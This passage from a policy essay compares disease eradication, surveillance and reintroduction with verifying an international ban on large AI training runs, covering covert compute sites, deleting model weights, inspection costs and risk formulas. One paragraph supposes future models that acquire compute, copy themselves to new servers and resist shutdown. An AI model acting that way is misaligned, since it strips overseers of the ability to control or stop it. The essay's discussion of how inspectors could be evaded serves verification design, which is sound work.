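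Chip records would not fill the gap in the right-hand column, since an error of a million H100-equivalents could hide a project as large as those of the leading companies in 2025. Electricity data could make finding no small private sites stronger evidence that none exist, but only where the government cooperates.

A truthful certificate might read: "In the past year we found no indication of an undeclared site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in the countries that admitted us. In blind tests we found at least 90 per cent of planted sites of that size." It would also include the margin of error in the accounts of the declared sites. If the blind tests did not include disguised sites, the inspectors would have to disclose that in the certificate.

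Even with such a certificate, a good deal of training could go undetected. In a year, one hidden site with 10,000 chips could do 160 times as much training as MIRI's draft allows under its limit of 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, a developer would need to combine about seven such sites. Inspectors who are fairly good at finding sites just below 10,000 chips would probably find at least one of the seven, unless the same disguise hid them all. The certificate would therefore be reasonable support for a ban at 10^27 FLOP but almost none for a ban at 10^24.

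How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that the two governments based these numbers on how much uncertainty they would tolerate, not on seismology. Inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement can cite every imaginable way to evade it as proof that it cannot be verified. "We will not prove the negative," he writes. He wants states instead to agree in advance on how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon.

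The speed of detection matters as much as its probability. A polio certificate issued two years after the last case is still useful, but 10,000 hidden chips could finish an illegal training run in days. If inspectors discovered the run at the end of the year, they could correct the record, but the developer might already have copied the model to other machines.

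## Reintroduction: how a disease or a capability returns

Inspectors could shut down an illegal AI project and later find its model running somewhere else, because someone had kept a copy. Epidemiologists use the term "reintroduction" for the return of a disease to a place that had got rid of it. The disease can come from laboratory samples, a live vaccine, a neighbouring country, or people who know how to rebuild a virus. A banned AI capability could return in similar ways, some of which would be harder to block.

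### A smallpox death in Birmingham

In August 1978, less than ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill in Birmingham, England. She was a photographer at the university's medical school and worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the smallpox virus. Doctors took almost two weeks to recognise the disease, which nobody expected to see in England. Health workers then traced and vaccinated several hundred people, and only Parker's mother caught the disease, in a mild form. Parker died on 11 September. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. But a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has proved how the virus reached her.

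Smallpox had escaped from British laboratories before. A photographer in the same building caught a milder form in 1966, at the start of an outbreak of about 70 cases. In 1973 an infected technician from a London laboratory passed the virus to two people visiting another patient in her hospital ward, and both died.

More than 70 laboratories held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. WHO persuaded them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two official collections remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Moscow that is now at the Vector institute in Siberia. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying them. Those who want to keep the virus say that researchers need it to test vaccines and drugs, and that destroying the official collections would do nothing about any secret ones. Those who want to destroy it fear another escape, which would now be more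 dangerous than in 1978. Routine vaccination ended in the late 1970s, and Raina MacIntyre, an Australian biosecurity researcher, thinks that even people vaccinated in the 1960s have very little immunity left (quoted in Geddes, 2024, *From smallpox to mpox*).

The official list of collections was incomplete. In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow. The United States had sincerely believed that all its smallpox virus was in Atlanta, so interviewing officials would not have revealed the vials.

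Rinderpest virus was also widely scattered. A survey conducted after the disease was declared eradicated in 2011 found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries still held the virus, including weakened vaccine strains. The international agencies asked them to destroy it or send it to a few approved laboratories. The Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had one of the largest collections, sequenced its samples and destroyed them in 2019.

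### Nobody can prove that a model is gone

The AI equivalent of a stored virus is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. A file that size fits on an ordinary hard drive, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. Unlike a vial of virus, the copy doesn't need a freezer and is as good as the original.

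Barnett regards verifying the deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips, and developers save more copies as it proceeds. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded all of these, someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. A developer who owned the building could do this much more easily than a foreign spy. An honest developer could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival state that it had.

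Running a stolen copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it did. Barnett estimates that a model whose training needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 without registering them. Monitors who found every large training site could therefore still miss someone running a model produced at one of them. To prevent this, a government would have to track much smaller groups of chips. For this reason, Barnett thinks it would be far cheaper never to let anyone train a dangerous model.

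A file of weights is less dangerous than an escaped virus in one respect, because it does nothing until someone runs it. Future models might not need a person to run them if they could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. If such a model were also dangerous, governments would have few good options. Barnett cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, of measures as drastic as shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions to disable electronics. Even those might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

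Detection is therefore much less valuable once training ends. Inspectors who find a half-finished run can stop it by seizing the chips. If they arrive a month after the run has finished, they may seize all the chips and still miss several copies of the model stored elsewhere.

### Polio from the vaccine

Most children paralysed by polio today have caught a virus descended from the oral vaccine. The vaccine contains live virus, which can pass from a vaccinated child to others. It soon dies out if most of them are vaccinated, but in a poorly vaccinated community it can keep spreading for many months and regain its ability to paralyse.

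The type 2 strain in the vaccine was the biggest problem. By 2015, when the global commission declared wild type 2 eradicated, the vaccine was the only remaining source of that type outside laboratories. The polio programme decided to remove type 2 from the vaccine everywhere at once, so that no country still using it could pass the virus to one that had stopped. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the old oral vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. Planners expected a few outbreaks and thought they could stop them quickly. The table shows how many people vaccine-derived type 2 paralysed in outbreaks over the following years, with later figures rounded.

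| Year | Paralysed patients |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 96 |
| 2018 | 71 |
| 2019 | 366 |
| 2020 | 1,080 |
| 2021 | 680 |
| 2022 | 690 |
| 2023 | 395 |
| 2024 | 300 |

The virus was already spreading in places that vaccinators had not reached. Children born after the switch had no immunity to type 2 in the gut, so each year there were more people the virus could infect. As in Israel in 2013, injected vaccine did little to stop the spread. To end the outbreaks, health workers had to use live type 2 vaccine again, and where they vaccinated too few children, that vaccine started new outbreaks. In 2021 they began using a version of it that is less likely to regain its strength. An evaluation commissioned by the polio programme concluded in 2024 that the switch had failed.

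The outbreaks continue, but polio detections in Africa are falling. Nigeria had reported its 25th case of 2026 by early June, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*, a news summary from the University of Minnesota. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports 183 detections in WHO's African Region so far that year.

A ban on training would also leave people using weaker versions of the models it prohibits. Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous and because a ban that took them away would be much less popular. But someone could train an existing model further. MIRI's draft would limit such post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach in about five months. Inspectors would have no particular reason to look at such a small cluster.

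Vaccine virus regains its strength by chance, but a person has to decide to modify a model. How much this difference matters depends on how far existing models are from being dangerous, which nobody can measure reliably. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the threshold only after developers have crossed it.

### Screwworm and measles

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle and other warm-blooded animals. The United States fought it by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, since females that mated with them had no offspring. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, dates the campaign's success to 1966. But flies kept arriving from Mexico, and the United States recorded 95,000 cases in 1972. The United States and its partners then drove the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and held it in Panama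 by continually releasing sterile flies there. By the Dahlem definitions this was only elimination, though Americans often call it eradication.

In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica found a new outbreak of screwworm, which spread through the rest of Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026 those countries had reported more than 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 infested people. The US animal-health service confirmed the outbreak's first American case on 3 June, in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. The US had 116 cases by 6 November. *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports more than 100 cases in November alone, over half the total since June.

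In APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*, a senior official recalls that every model had predicted the fly's arrival in 2025. But the authorities didn't have enough sterile flies, and Davies (2026), in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, reports that the shortage is still hampering the response. A Mexican factory that once produced about 500 million a week had closed in the early 2010s, when the barrier in Panama seemed secure. A Texas plant that can supply 300 million a week is due to open in April 2027. An AI inspectorate that found no violations for a decade might lose staff and laboratories in the same way, and could then detect a violation but do little about it.

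Measles also came back from abroad, but its return depended on conditions in the country it reached. The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, and travellers continued to bring it in. For years the country averaged about 180 cases annually. In 2026 it had recorded 5,412 cases and 10 deaths by mid-November, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). Many experts blame falling vaccination. The share of children starting school with the measles vaccine fell from 95 per cent in 2019–20 to 92 per cent in 2025–26, which raised the unvaccinated share from 5 to 8 per cent, an increase of more than half.

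A country loses its elimination status when one strain of measles has circulated there for at least 12 months. Repeated imports do not count, so officials have to tell a single long chain of infection from several short ones. In June, CIDRAP reported that the news organisation ProPublica had analysed more than 1,800 measles genomes and found that the virus spreading in Utah was very closely related to the one that began spreading in West Texas in January 2025. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office, withdrew the elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia.

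Inspectors who seized a forbidden AI model would similarly need to determine whether it was a copy of an old model or had been trained recently. If it were a copy, they would need to find out who had leaked it. If it were new, they would need to look for hidden chips.

Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the Americas first eliminated measles in 2016, later lost that status, and regained it in 2024 after Venezuela and Brazil stopped their outbreaks. The region lost it again in November 2025 because of an outbreak in Canada, which Canada has since stopped, according to PAHO's director in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). Supporters of an AI ban doubt that the world could recover in this way from a superintelligence.

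A state outside an AI agreement could become a source of reintroduction, as Panama did in 2023. Border officials can inspect cattle, but a model trained abroad can enter a country as an encrypted file, or stay abroad and be used over the internet. The agreement's members would therefore have to prevent the training itself, by keeping chips from states that refused to join. Barnett thinks that a coalition could manage a few such states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but that tracking could become infeasible if they had enough chips. He notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it began.

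### What people know how to rebuild

In 2018 Canadian researchers published their reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to have vanished from nature. Their work suggested that a virus might return even after every sample had been destroyed. Researchers had already made poliovirus in a laboratory. For this reason, David Heymann, a London epidemiologist whom Geddes interviewed, would be wary of ending polio vaccination even after eradication. But eradication is partly defined by being able to stop vaccinating, so on his view the campaign could reach zero infections and still not achieve its full aim.

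Much of the knowledge needed to train powerful AI is already public. Thousands of people have read the papers that describe how current models work. The leading companies and some smaller groups still publish research on spreading training over many sites. A treaty could stop new papers but could not recall those already published.

New knowledge also weakens compute thresholds by reducing the computation a given model takes. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, according to Barnett. If the computation falls by a factor of a each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 / log a years. The table applies this formula to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The middle row uses an intermediate rate chosen for comparison.

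| Yearly reduction | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A developer would now need about 26,000 H100s to train this model in 90 days. If the compute required fell a hundredfold, 260 would be enough, which is too few to stand out in satellite images. After another hundredfold reduction, three would be enough. Estimates vary widely, so it is hard to say how long any fixed threshold would remain useful.

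These rates come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips and testing ideas on ever larger models. A ban on large training runs would probably slow progress, even if research stayed legal, because researchers could no longer check whether a method that worked on a small model also worked on a large one. But many useful experiments are small enough that the draft's limits would still permit them.

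A different kind of AI might also escape a rule based on training computation, much as mpox became more common after smallpox was eradicated. Mpox is a related virus that people can catch from animals, and the smallpox vaccine had given some protection against it. WHO supported active surveillance for mpox from 1981 to 1986, but afterwards hardly anyone measured how common it was. When Anne Rimoin of the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues searched parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the mid-2000s, they found mpox about 20 times as often as researchers had in the 1980s. People who had received the smallpox vaccine were about one-fifth as likely to catch it. Geddes reports that an outbreak in 2022–23 caused at least 99,176 cases worldwide.

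The AI counterpart of mpox might be a new training method that needs far less computation, or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Barnett considers such a training method speculative. Longer computation already improves current models, but if making a model dangerous this way took enormous amounts of computation, the work might have to run on large clusters that inspectors were already watching.

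### Banning the research

MIRI proposes restricting research as well as chips. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Ideally, it would cover only research that makes AI more capable in general or makes distributed training easier, and would leave narrow, safe uses alone. That line would be hard to draw because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well on a general one.

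Even an imperfectly enforced research ban could gain time. If it slowed the yearly reduction in computation needs from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold reduction would take 11 years instead of four. If efficiency grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would take 48 years. MIRI expects that a ban might have to last for decades, so only the 10 per cent rate would keep the original threshold useful for most of that time.

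Research is much harder to observe than training. A researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few legal chips, without cooling towers or an unusual electricity bill. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but some might move to countries that refused to cooperate. A government could also keep inspectors away from a secret programme by declaring the research classified, and governments with no such programme would find that hard to prove.

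The main advantage for monitors is that very few people can advance frontier AI, fewer than nuclear inspectors have to track. If twenty of them stopped publishing and moved to a government laboratory in the same year, their colleagues would notice.

AI systems that do AI research would remove that advantage. A developer with a copy of such a system could improve training methods without recruiting anyone whose absence might attract attention. Hidden chips would also become more useful. If each copy needed 16 H100s, a stock of 10,000 could run 625 copies day and night. They could do theoretical work and write code without a large training run, although they would need some of the chips to test their ideas.

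Interviews with human scientists would reveal little about such a project. Governments would instead have to check what models were doing on small clusters, which Barnett considers much harder than watching for large training runs. He therefore considers a model dangerous if it can automate AI research, even if it could do no direct harm itself. AI companies are trying to build such models, and today's systems already do part of that research. If a research ban began after the companies had succeeded, it would have to control copies of software as well as people.

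### Why the risk does not fall to zero

As long as new covert projects can still start, the risk settles at a level we can calculate with a simple formula. Let r be the probability that a new project starts in a given year, S again be the system sensitivity for one year, and P be the probability that a hidden project exists at the start of a year.

A year without a detection lowers P, as the updating formula for silent years shows, and the possibility of a new project then raises it again. After many silent years the two effects balance at

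P = r/S

provided that r is smaller than S. With r at 2 per cent and S at 50 per cent, P settles at 4 per cent. A silent year lowers it to about 2 per cent, and the chance of a new project brings it back to 4.

The same result follows from how long projects last. If r is 2 per cent, a new project starts about once in 50 years. If monitors have an even chance of finding it each year, it lasts two years on average. A project is therefore present at the start of about two years in every 50, or 4 per cent. The table gives the level at which P settles for other values.

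| Yearly chance of a new project | S = 90% | S = 50% | S = 20% | S = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| 4% | 4.4% | 8% | 20% | 80% |

(With a sensitivity of 5 per cent, it would take decades to reach these levels.)

Improving a poor search reduces the risk much more than improving a good one. At r = 2 per cent, raising S from 5 to 50 per cent cuts the risk from 40 per cent to 4 per cent. Raising S further to 90 per cent cuts it only to 2.2 per cent, and even a perfect yearly search would leave a risk of 2 per cent, because a project could have started since the last search. To reduce the risk further, monitors would have to search more often or make new projects less likely.

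A small yearly risk also adds up over a long ban. With r at 2 per cent, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one project will start within 30 years. If S is 50 per cent, the chance that at least one will escape its first yearly search is 26 per cent. The 45 per cent figure may be more relevant where a project can do damage quickly.

The formula assumes that monitors could eventually find any project, but projects they can never find accumulate. If one in ten new projects is undetectable and none of these ends on its own, the chance that at least one undetectable project exists reaches about 6 per cent after 30 years, in addition to the risk from detectable projects.

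The values of r and S will also change over time. After the last natural case of smallpox, the virus could return only from a laboratory, so closing laboratories lowered r. Under an AI ban, falling computation needs would raise r, because more people could afford a covert project, and lower S, because each project would be smaller and harder to find. If r doubled from 2 to 4 per cent while S halved from 50 to 25 per cent, the long-run risk would rise fourfold, from 4 to 16 per cent.

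## The cost of finding the last cases

Sensitive surveillance costs money every year, even when inspectors find nothing. A search has to cover every place where the disease might be, so it costs about as much when ten cases remain as when ten thousand do. If yearly spending stays the same while cases fall to a tenth, the cost per case rises tenfold.

*WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Pakistan had found only three polio cases in 2026 by late July. The country had more than 400,000 polio workers, 12,500 sites where health staff report paralysis and 127 sewage sampling sites. Closing most of the reporting sites would have saved money, but nobody knew which of them the next paralysed child would come to. Pakistan had nine more cases by 4 December.

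### Dollars per case

The main smallpox campaign, from 1967 to 1979, cost about $300 million, perhaps $2 billion in today's money. Spread evenly, that is $23 million a year. At least 10 million people caught smallpox in 1967, which works out to about $2 per case. In 1977, when health workers recorded some 3,200 cases in Somalia, the same yearly sum worked out to about $7,000 per case.

Polio has cost far more, about $20 billion since 1988. That total is implied by Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* (2025), which reports that the United States has given $4.5 billion, or 22.6 per cent. The table divides each year's money by that year's cases. The last column also counts people paralysed by type 2 virus from the vaccine, because the campaign spends heavily on those outbreaks.

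| Year | Money | Wild cases | Per wild case | Per wild or type 2 vaccine-derived case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $705 million | 1,997 | $0.35 million | $0.35 million |
| 2018 | $939 million | 33 | $28 million | $9 million |
| 2021 | $730 million | 6 | $122 million | $1.1 million |
| 2022 | $896 million | 30 | $30 million | $1.2 million |
| 2025 | $1,109 million | 52 | $21 million | below $6 million |

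The 2006 figure is what the campaign said it needed, as reported in Down To Earth's *Polio control needs money. Ouch*. The next three are spending by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, from its *Expenditures 2018* (2024) and *Expenditures 2022* (2024). The last is a budget.

These accounts leave out a good deal of spending. The spending reports cover only WHO and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, according to GPEI's *Expenditure Information*. GPEI's *2024 Non-Financial Resource Requirement* (2025) lists another $491 million that three donors gave outside the official budget in 2024. But much of the money in the table pays for vaccinating children, so the table overstates the cost of searching alone.

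World Bank economists estimated that the Guinea worm campaign cost about $87 million from 1987 to 1998, or $7 million a year. Health workers counted some 890,000 cases in 1989 and 79,000 in 1998, so at that average the cost per case rose from $8 to about $90. At the same annual spending, each of the ten human cases in 2025 would have cost $700,000. The real figure was probably higher, since national programmes now check more than a million reported infections a year. If infections found in animals are counted too, $7 million comes to about $10,000 per infection.

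A campaign with a high cost per case is not necessarily wasting money. Polio's most expensive year in the table, 2021, was also the year with the fewest wild cases. The ratio includes only the cases that occurred, not those the campaign prevented. WHO estimates that about 20 million people can walk today who would otherwise have been paralysed by polio. Dividing $20 billion by that number gives about $1,000 per person, although ordinary vaccination would have protected some of them without a campaign. A donor deciding whether to continue needs to know how many people would be paralysed if the campaign stopped, which can't be worked out from the cost of the latest case.

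### Missed deadlines and smaller budgets

The first target date for eradicating polio was 2000, Arab News reports. In October 2023, the campaign's board still planned to stop wild polio in the next low-transmission season and certify eradication in 2026, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2024). Nine months later, the board moved the targets to the end of 2027 for wild polio and the end of 2029 for type 2 vaccine-derived polio. The extension raised the strategy's cost from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion, according to VaccineNation's *Global polio eradication initiative faces challenges*. The three extra years added $2.1 billion, or $700 million a year.

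Donors then reduced their support. GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) records a 2026 budget of $786 million, 29 per cent less than in 2025. The board tried to protect funding for Pakistan and Afghanistan, which fell by 18 per cent. Funding for surveillance in other countries fell by 34 per cent, and the plan published by GPEI (2025) would end support for surveillance in countries without polio.

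The cuts make it harder to notice the virus outside the places where it is known to be, even though it makes sense to spend the remaining money in those places. The board's chairman, Chris Elias, warned that earlier cuts had left gaps in detection. Zakaria Sbitri, who represented the donors, feared that cutting both surveillance and outbreak response would delay the discovery of outbreaks and make them more expensive to contain. Nobody knows how closely sensitivity follows spending, but if a third less money made surveillance a third less sensitive, the long-run risk of an undetected outbreak would rise by half under the formula P = r/S.

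In December 2025 donors pledged $1.9 billion to eradicate polio, which reduced the funding shortfall up to 2029 to $440 million, according to Arab News' *Global leaders commit $1.9 billion to eradicate polio amid funding cuts*. The United States pledged $46 million, compared with the about $230 million it gave in 2023, Health Policy Watch reports. Britain has since decided to end its direct funding, a decision that doctors criticise in *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026).

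### The economic case for finishing

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, describes eradication as an all-or-nothing good. If 99 out of 100 countries get rid of a disease, all of them must keep vaccinating until the last one does too, because the disease can return from there. Eradication therefore depends on the country least able or least willing to finish.

Suppose that each of 100 countries spends $10 million a year on vaccination against a disease that survives in only one of them, and that ending it there would cost $300 million. That country may decide that saving $10 million a year is not worth the expense. The other 99 would together save $990 million a year, so they would gain even if they paid the full $300 million, though each would prefer the others to pay. Smallpox eradication brought similar gains. It saves the world more than $1 billion a year,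 and the United States is said to recoup its contribution every 26 days.

Money alone may not persuade the last country. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* reports that Liam Donaldson, who chairs polio's independent monitoring board, worries that people see eradication as "something 'the West wants'". He suggested making a committee of the region's health ministers responsible for stopping wild polio in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

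In 2006 Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner argued in *Science* that the world should settle for controlling polio rather than eradicating it. Arita and Fenner had helped lead the eradication of smallpox. Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007). They modelled two kinds of control in poorer countries over 20 years. Routine vaccination alone would cost about $3.5 billion and leave roughly 200,000 people paralysed every year. Holding the number to about 1,500 a year would cost about $10 billion, because vaccination campaigns would have to continue indefinitely. They concluded that eradication would prevent more cases and cost less in the long run than control, even if finishing took several billion dollars more.

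They also modelled wavering donor support. As cases fall, the cost per case rises, and donors start to think their money would be better spent on another disease. Vaccination declines, an outbreak follows and donors return. In the model, this cycle cost more than steady effort, paralysed more people and never achieved eradication.

That conclusion holds only if eradication is technically achievable, which was the point in dispute. The campaign has since spent about $15 billion. The model's $10 billion is discounted, so later spending counts for less, and at a typical 3 per cent rate it corresponds to about $13 billion in actual spending. The world has therefore paid roughly the price of the stricter form of control. It had well under 1,500 cases in most of those years, but it has not achieved eradication.

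Another objection is that eradicating polio will save less money than eradicating smallpox did. Many countries will probably keep giving injected polio vaccine after eradication, and the plans described by fundsforNGOs (2026) include surveillance, outbreak response and secure storage of the virus after the world is certified polio-free.

Like an eradication campaign, an AI ban would depend on its weakest member, since one country without competent inspectors could host a covert project. Eradicating a disease lets everyone stop vaccinating, but the members of a ban would have to keep paying for inspections as long as anyone could still start a project. The economic case for a ban therefore has to rest on the harm it prevents.

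### How many buildings would inspectors have to visit?

We can calculate how the cost of finding hidden AI sites rises as their number falls. Suppose that D hidden sites are scattered among N buildings that could hold one, and that inspectors visit n of the buildings at random, none of them twice. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All D escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, that probability must be 0.05, which gives

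n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/D))

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American business sites could run 16 H100s without the chips' power use standing out, because each site uses more than five times as much power as the chips would. He assumes inspectors have two years, about the longest a covert run would be worth continuing before better methods overtook it. The table compares the results with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes each year. Parshall's own counts stop at 13 sites, and the last two rows extend his calculation.

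| Training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits a year | Compared with OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 9% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 80% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 91,000 | 300% |
| Any run on one site | 1 | 112,000 | 370% |

When there are more than about ten hidden sites, the formula is close to 3N/D, so if the number of sites falls to a tenth, inspectors need about ten times as many visits. The increase levels off at the bottom of the table because the most inspectors can do is visit every building. Parshall concludes that the workload is often similar to OSHA's, which is fair for runs of 10^25 FLOP and above. At the limit in MIRI's draft, 10^24 FLOP, the workload would be three times as large.

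OSHA's budget has been about $600 million a year, or $20,000 per inspection if we ignore its other work. At that price, looking for 131 sites would cost about $53 million a year and looking for 13 would cost $480 million. Looking for a single site, with chips worth about $500,000, would cost $2.2 billion a year, nearly three times the 2026 polio budget.

Finding every site is much harder than finding one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 131, inspectors would have to visit all but about 90 of the 235,000 buildings, 44 times as many as they would need for the same chance of finding at least one. They would find sites at a steady rate, averaging one in every 1,800 visits, because they could cross each building off the list. Health workers can't cross off a village, since the infection may return. The same problem would arise if owners moved chips into buildings that inspectors had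 already visited.

One find could also lead to others. Health workers who found a smallpox patient asked whom the patient had met. Sites that train one model together must exchange updates, so inspectors could look for the other sites in a seized machine's network records. They could also check its purchase papers and question the people who maintained it. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one repair visit a year. A technician who looked after all 131 sites would know where they were.

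### If the assumptions are wrong

The calculation assumes that every visit to the right building succeeds. But an owner might switch the chips off before the inspector arrives, or disguise them as ordinary servers. If only half of the visits to the right building succeed, Parshall's count for 13 sites doubles to 48,000 visits a year. For a single site, inspectors would have to go through the whole list 4.4 times, or about 517,000 visits a year. Even that estimate is optimistic, since a site hidden well enough to escape detection on one visit will probably escape it on the next.

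It also assumes that electricity data rule out every building that uses less than five times the power of the chips. Parshall's simple test of monthly consumption missed some of those sites, and adding them back to the list nearly doubles the number of random visits. Newer chips also make the list longer. The most efficient designs deliver the computing power of 16 H100s on about 15 kilowatts instead of 26, so smaller businesses could hide them.

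Fewer businesses are large enough to hide a larger site. A developer who did a 10^25 FLOP training run at a single site of 2,048 chips could hide the site in fewer than a thousand places, and inspectors would need only 329 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But inspectors may not know the size of the sites they are looking for, and if they have to cover every size at once, Parshall's estimate for a 10^25 run rises from 24,000 visits to 40,000.

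The figures cover only the United States, which uses about a seventh of the world's electricity. If the number of potential hiding places is proportional to electricity use, the world has about 1.6 million of them, and looking for one site would take some 780,000 visits a year. Sites with their own generators would not appear in the electricity data.

By contrast, the two-year period hardly affects inspectors' yearly workload unless the project uses only a few sites. A developer could finish in one year by using twice as many sites. Inspectors would then need to make half as many visits, but in half the time.

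Choosing sites at random is the most pessimistic assumption, since inspectors would also have tips, chip sales records and suspicious electricity bills. But random visits can reach places that nobody suspects.

### Privacy, false alarms and idle chips

Most of the people inspectors visited would be innocent. In the search for 131 sites, inspectors would enter about 5,300 buildings over two years and find, on average, three hidden sites. Each of the other visits would interrupt someone's work and might expose trade secrets.

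Automatic alarms could put far more people under suspicion. Parshall tested a detector that looked for the rhythm of training and set it to raise about one false alarm a day on each feeder, a line that carries power from a substation towards customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, so that setting would produce about six million false alarms a month nationwide. Getting down to one a month would mean cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of about six million, and he points out that nobody could check such a low rate directly without an enormous amount of data.

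Inspectors can correctly detect a banned activity and still blame the wrong people. When authorities in the Chinese province of Jiangsu traced 4,502 internet addresses used for cryptocurrency mining, about 21 per cent belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines other people had hijacked. An AI inspectorate would need to let owners contest a finding before it announced a violation.

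Electricity records also reveal when people are at home and how they live. Sacramento's utility sent police lists of heavy users 90 times. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold for listing a household fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, which brought in many more homes. Privacy campaigners sued, and in 2025 a California court ruled against the bulk searches. A search for AI chips could avoid most homes because 16 H100s would be conspicuous there. American law also gives businesses less protection from inspection than homes. But if more efficient chips made smaller sites worth hiding, inspectors would have a reason to lower the threshold, as Sacramento did.

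Legal users of chips would bear some of the costs. If inspections kept 1 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents idle, the lost computing time would be worth about $3.5 billion a year at a typical 2025 rental price of $2 an hour. That is more than the visits in any row of the table would cost. The ban would also prevent people from training new models for medicine, science or business. Its supporters accept that loss for the sake of safety, but critics who consider the danger remote may see it as the biggest drawback.

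### Could AI make the search cheaper?

Software can scan millions of electricity records and satellite images far more cheaply than people can. The Russian telecommunications company MTS sells a program that looks for illegal cryptocurrency mines in smart-meter data, and credits it with finding several hundred since the beginning of 2024. But the electricity supplier in a single region, Irkutsk, estimated in August 2025 that the region had more than 8,000 suspected mining sites.

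Suppose a program could rank the 235,000 American buildings so well that the top tenth of the list contained 90 per cent of the hidden sites. Inspectors would then need about 590 visits over two years, instead of 5,300, to find any one of 131 hidden sites. If there were only one hidden site, 23,500 visits would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take another 106,000 visits, to half of the remaining buildings. The program would make typical sites much easier to find but would help much less with the few that looked least suspicious.

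Nobody has shown that a ranking this good is possible. A program needs examples of hidden sites to learn to recognise them, and hardly any examples exist. Planted test sites could supply some, but the program might then learn how testers hide sites rather than how real evaders do. Developers could also use AI to find out which buildings the inspectors' program would overlook.

AI can reduce the number of buildings inspectors need to visit, but someone would still have to visit the rest, because a government would probably want a person to see the chips before it accused anyone of breaking a treaty.

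### Paying for decades of silence

If a new covert project started only once in 50 years, inspectors making 24,000 visits a year would make 1.2 million visits, at a cost of $24 billion, for each project. This would look like very poor value by the measure used in the polio table.

The spending could still be worthwhile if a project could do enough damage. If the potential loss equaled the world's yearly economic output, around $110 trillion, spending $480 million a year would break even by lowering the yearly probability of that loss by about one in 230,000. People who think an undetected project could cause human extinction will find that easy to justify, while those who think such an outcome is practically impossible will see little return on the money. Decades without a discovery would not settle the argument, because the inspections might have prevented projects or there might have been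 none to prevent.

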